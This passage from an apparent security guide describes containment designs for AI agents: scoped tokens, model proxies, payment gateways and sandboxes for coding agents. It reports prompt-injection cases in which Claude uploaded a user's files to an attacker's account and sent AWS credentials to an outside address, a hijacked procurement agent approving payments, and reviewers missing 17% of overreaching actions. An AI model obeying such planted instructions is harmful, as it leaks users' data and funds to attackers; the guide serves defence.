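Minting is the better choice here because the agent may read hundreds of documents and nobody needs to inspect each read. Issuing the token only after web access closes also prevents the harmful sequence that matters most, without needing a gateway that keeps a history.

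The model proxy is necessary because the model provider is now the agent's main route to the outside world. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an outside researcher's attack on its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. A malicious file contained instructions and an attacker's API key, which Claude used to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on its list of approved domains. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's token, and now recommends treating each approved domain as permission to use everything the domain offers.

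The drawback is mostly inconvenience. If a contract raises a new question about market prices, the user has to start another session and type the question without the agent's help. The company also has to keep the library's permissions accurate, because the agent will find every document that someone shared too widely.

A malicious web page can still make the answer wrong, and the user may act on it. The answer could also include a link that sends contract data to an attacker if the user clicks it, so the interface should show web addresses as plain text. No control in the table reliably stops the agent from combining several contracts the user is allowed to read and revealing something the user was not meant to learn, such as a competitor's discount.

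### The invoice agent

The national agencies describe a very similar agent in their guidance. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent's identity is genuine.

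For the invoice agent, the company should split the work and proxy the payments:

- One component reads the mail with a mailbox token and extracts the invoices. It cannot pay.
- Another component proposes payments from the extracted fields. It cannot read the mail.
- The payment token exists only at a gateway, which is the agent's only exit. The gateway checks the payee list, confirms that the amount is an ordinary number of at most €5,000, and refuses a second payment for the same invoice.
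- Someone in accounts phones the supplier before the first payment to any changed bank account.
- The payment API keeps its own limits, including a daily total if the provider offers one.

A daily cap of €80,000, combined with phone calls about changed accounts, looks like a better choice than a cap of €25,000. Under the lower cap, 27 payments a day wait for approval. If each takes a minute, that is about 112 hours a year, with the risk of approval fatigue. The higher cap would cover a normal day's €74,000 without approvals. It would raise the most that a hijacked agent could pay out in a day by €55,000, but the money could go only to suppliers on the list, who are likely to return most of it. Forty phone calls a year, at 15 minutes each, take ten hours.

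The company would also pay for the gateway, for the service that keeps the daily total, and for someone to update both when the payment API changes. Because the gateway fails closed, a few payments will be late whenever it is down.

The largest remaining loss would come from an attacker taking over the gateway. The attacker would have the payment token and could ignore the payee list, so only the payment API's limits would apply. Without a daily limit on total payments at the API, the maximum loss would again be €3 million an hour. If the provider does not offer one, the company could keep a limited balance in the account the agent pays from. The controls would also not stop a fraudster who deceives the clerk making the phone call, or a genuine supplier who slightly inflates its invoices.

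The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would probably not approve of this agent, because they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying bills is neither. A company that followed their advice could let the agent prepare the day's payments and have a person release them as one batch. This needs much less software and takes perhaps half an hour of staff time a day. It is the better choice for a company that cannot maintain the gateway's rules, but the person will have to read 40 lines carefully every day even though almost all of them will be correct.

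### A coding agent with a shell

A coding agent needs a shell to compile and test programs, so most of what it does bypasses a tool gateway. Asking the developer to approve each command does not work well either. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

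A model's own judgement also fails when the user passes on the attack. In an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps told Claude to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections work in such a case, because the instructions came from the user.

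GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that uses those limits. The agent runs in a container with no secrets. A firewall restricts its connections, one proxy holds the key for the language model, and a separate MCP gateway holds the credentials for tools. While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but cannot write to it, and can only put proposed changes in a queue. After the agent exits, ordinary software checks that the changes are of a permitted type, enforces a maximum such as three pull requests (proposed code changes), and removes secrets and unwanted content.

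This design suits most coding agents that work on shared code, with a person reviewing each change before it is merged. It would have protected PocketOS as long as nobody copied the forgotten token into the container, because the agent would not have found the token and the firewall could have blocked the connection to Railway. Anthropic's hosted agents instead get Git access when their sandbox starts, so they can push code directly without handling the token. This is more convenient, but a hijacked agent could push anything the token allows.

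The main drawback of a container is the work of setting it up. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and many other files, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only copy of the machine's file system, hides selected parts of it, and provides writable space where needed. Tests that contact live services will fail unless someone approves the destination. A tightly sealed sandbox can also keep out the company's own security software. Customers complained to Anthropic about this with Claude Cowork, and Anthropic now lets their administrators export logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

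The sandbox also saves time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can run freely inside it.

The company should build the sandbox from standard parts where it can. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up in its products, but the proxy it had written itself failed.

Confidential source code can still leak to any destination the firewall permits, and a filter that removes known secrets may miss an encoded one. The more serious risk is a malicious change that passes review, because code written by an agent without credentials may later run in a release system that has them. The reviewer is then the last check before the code gets that access. The limit of three pull requests per run limits how much the reviewer has to read but doesn't restrict what the code can do.
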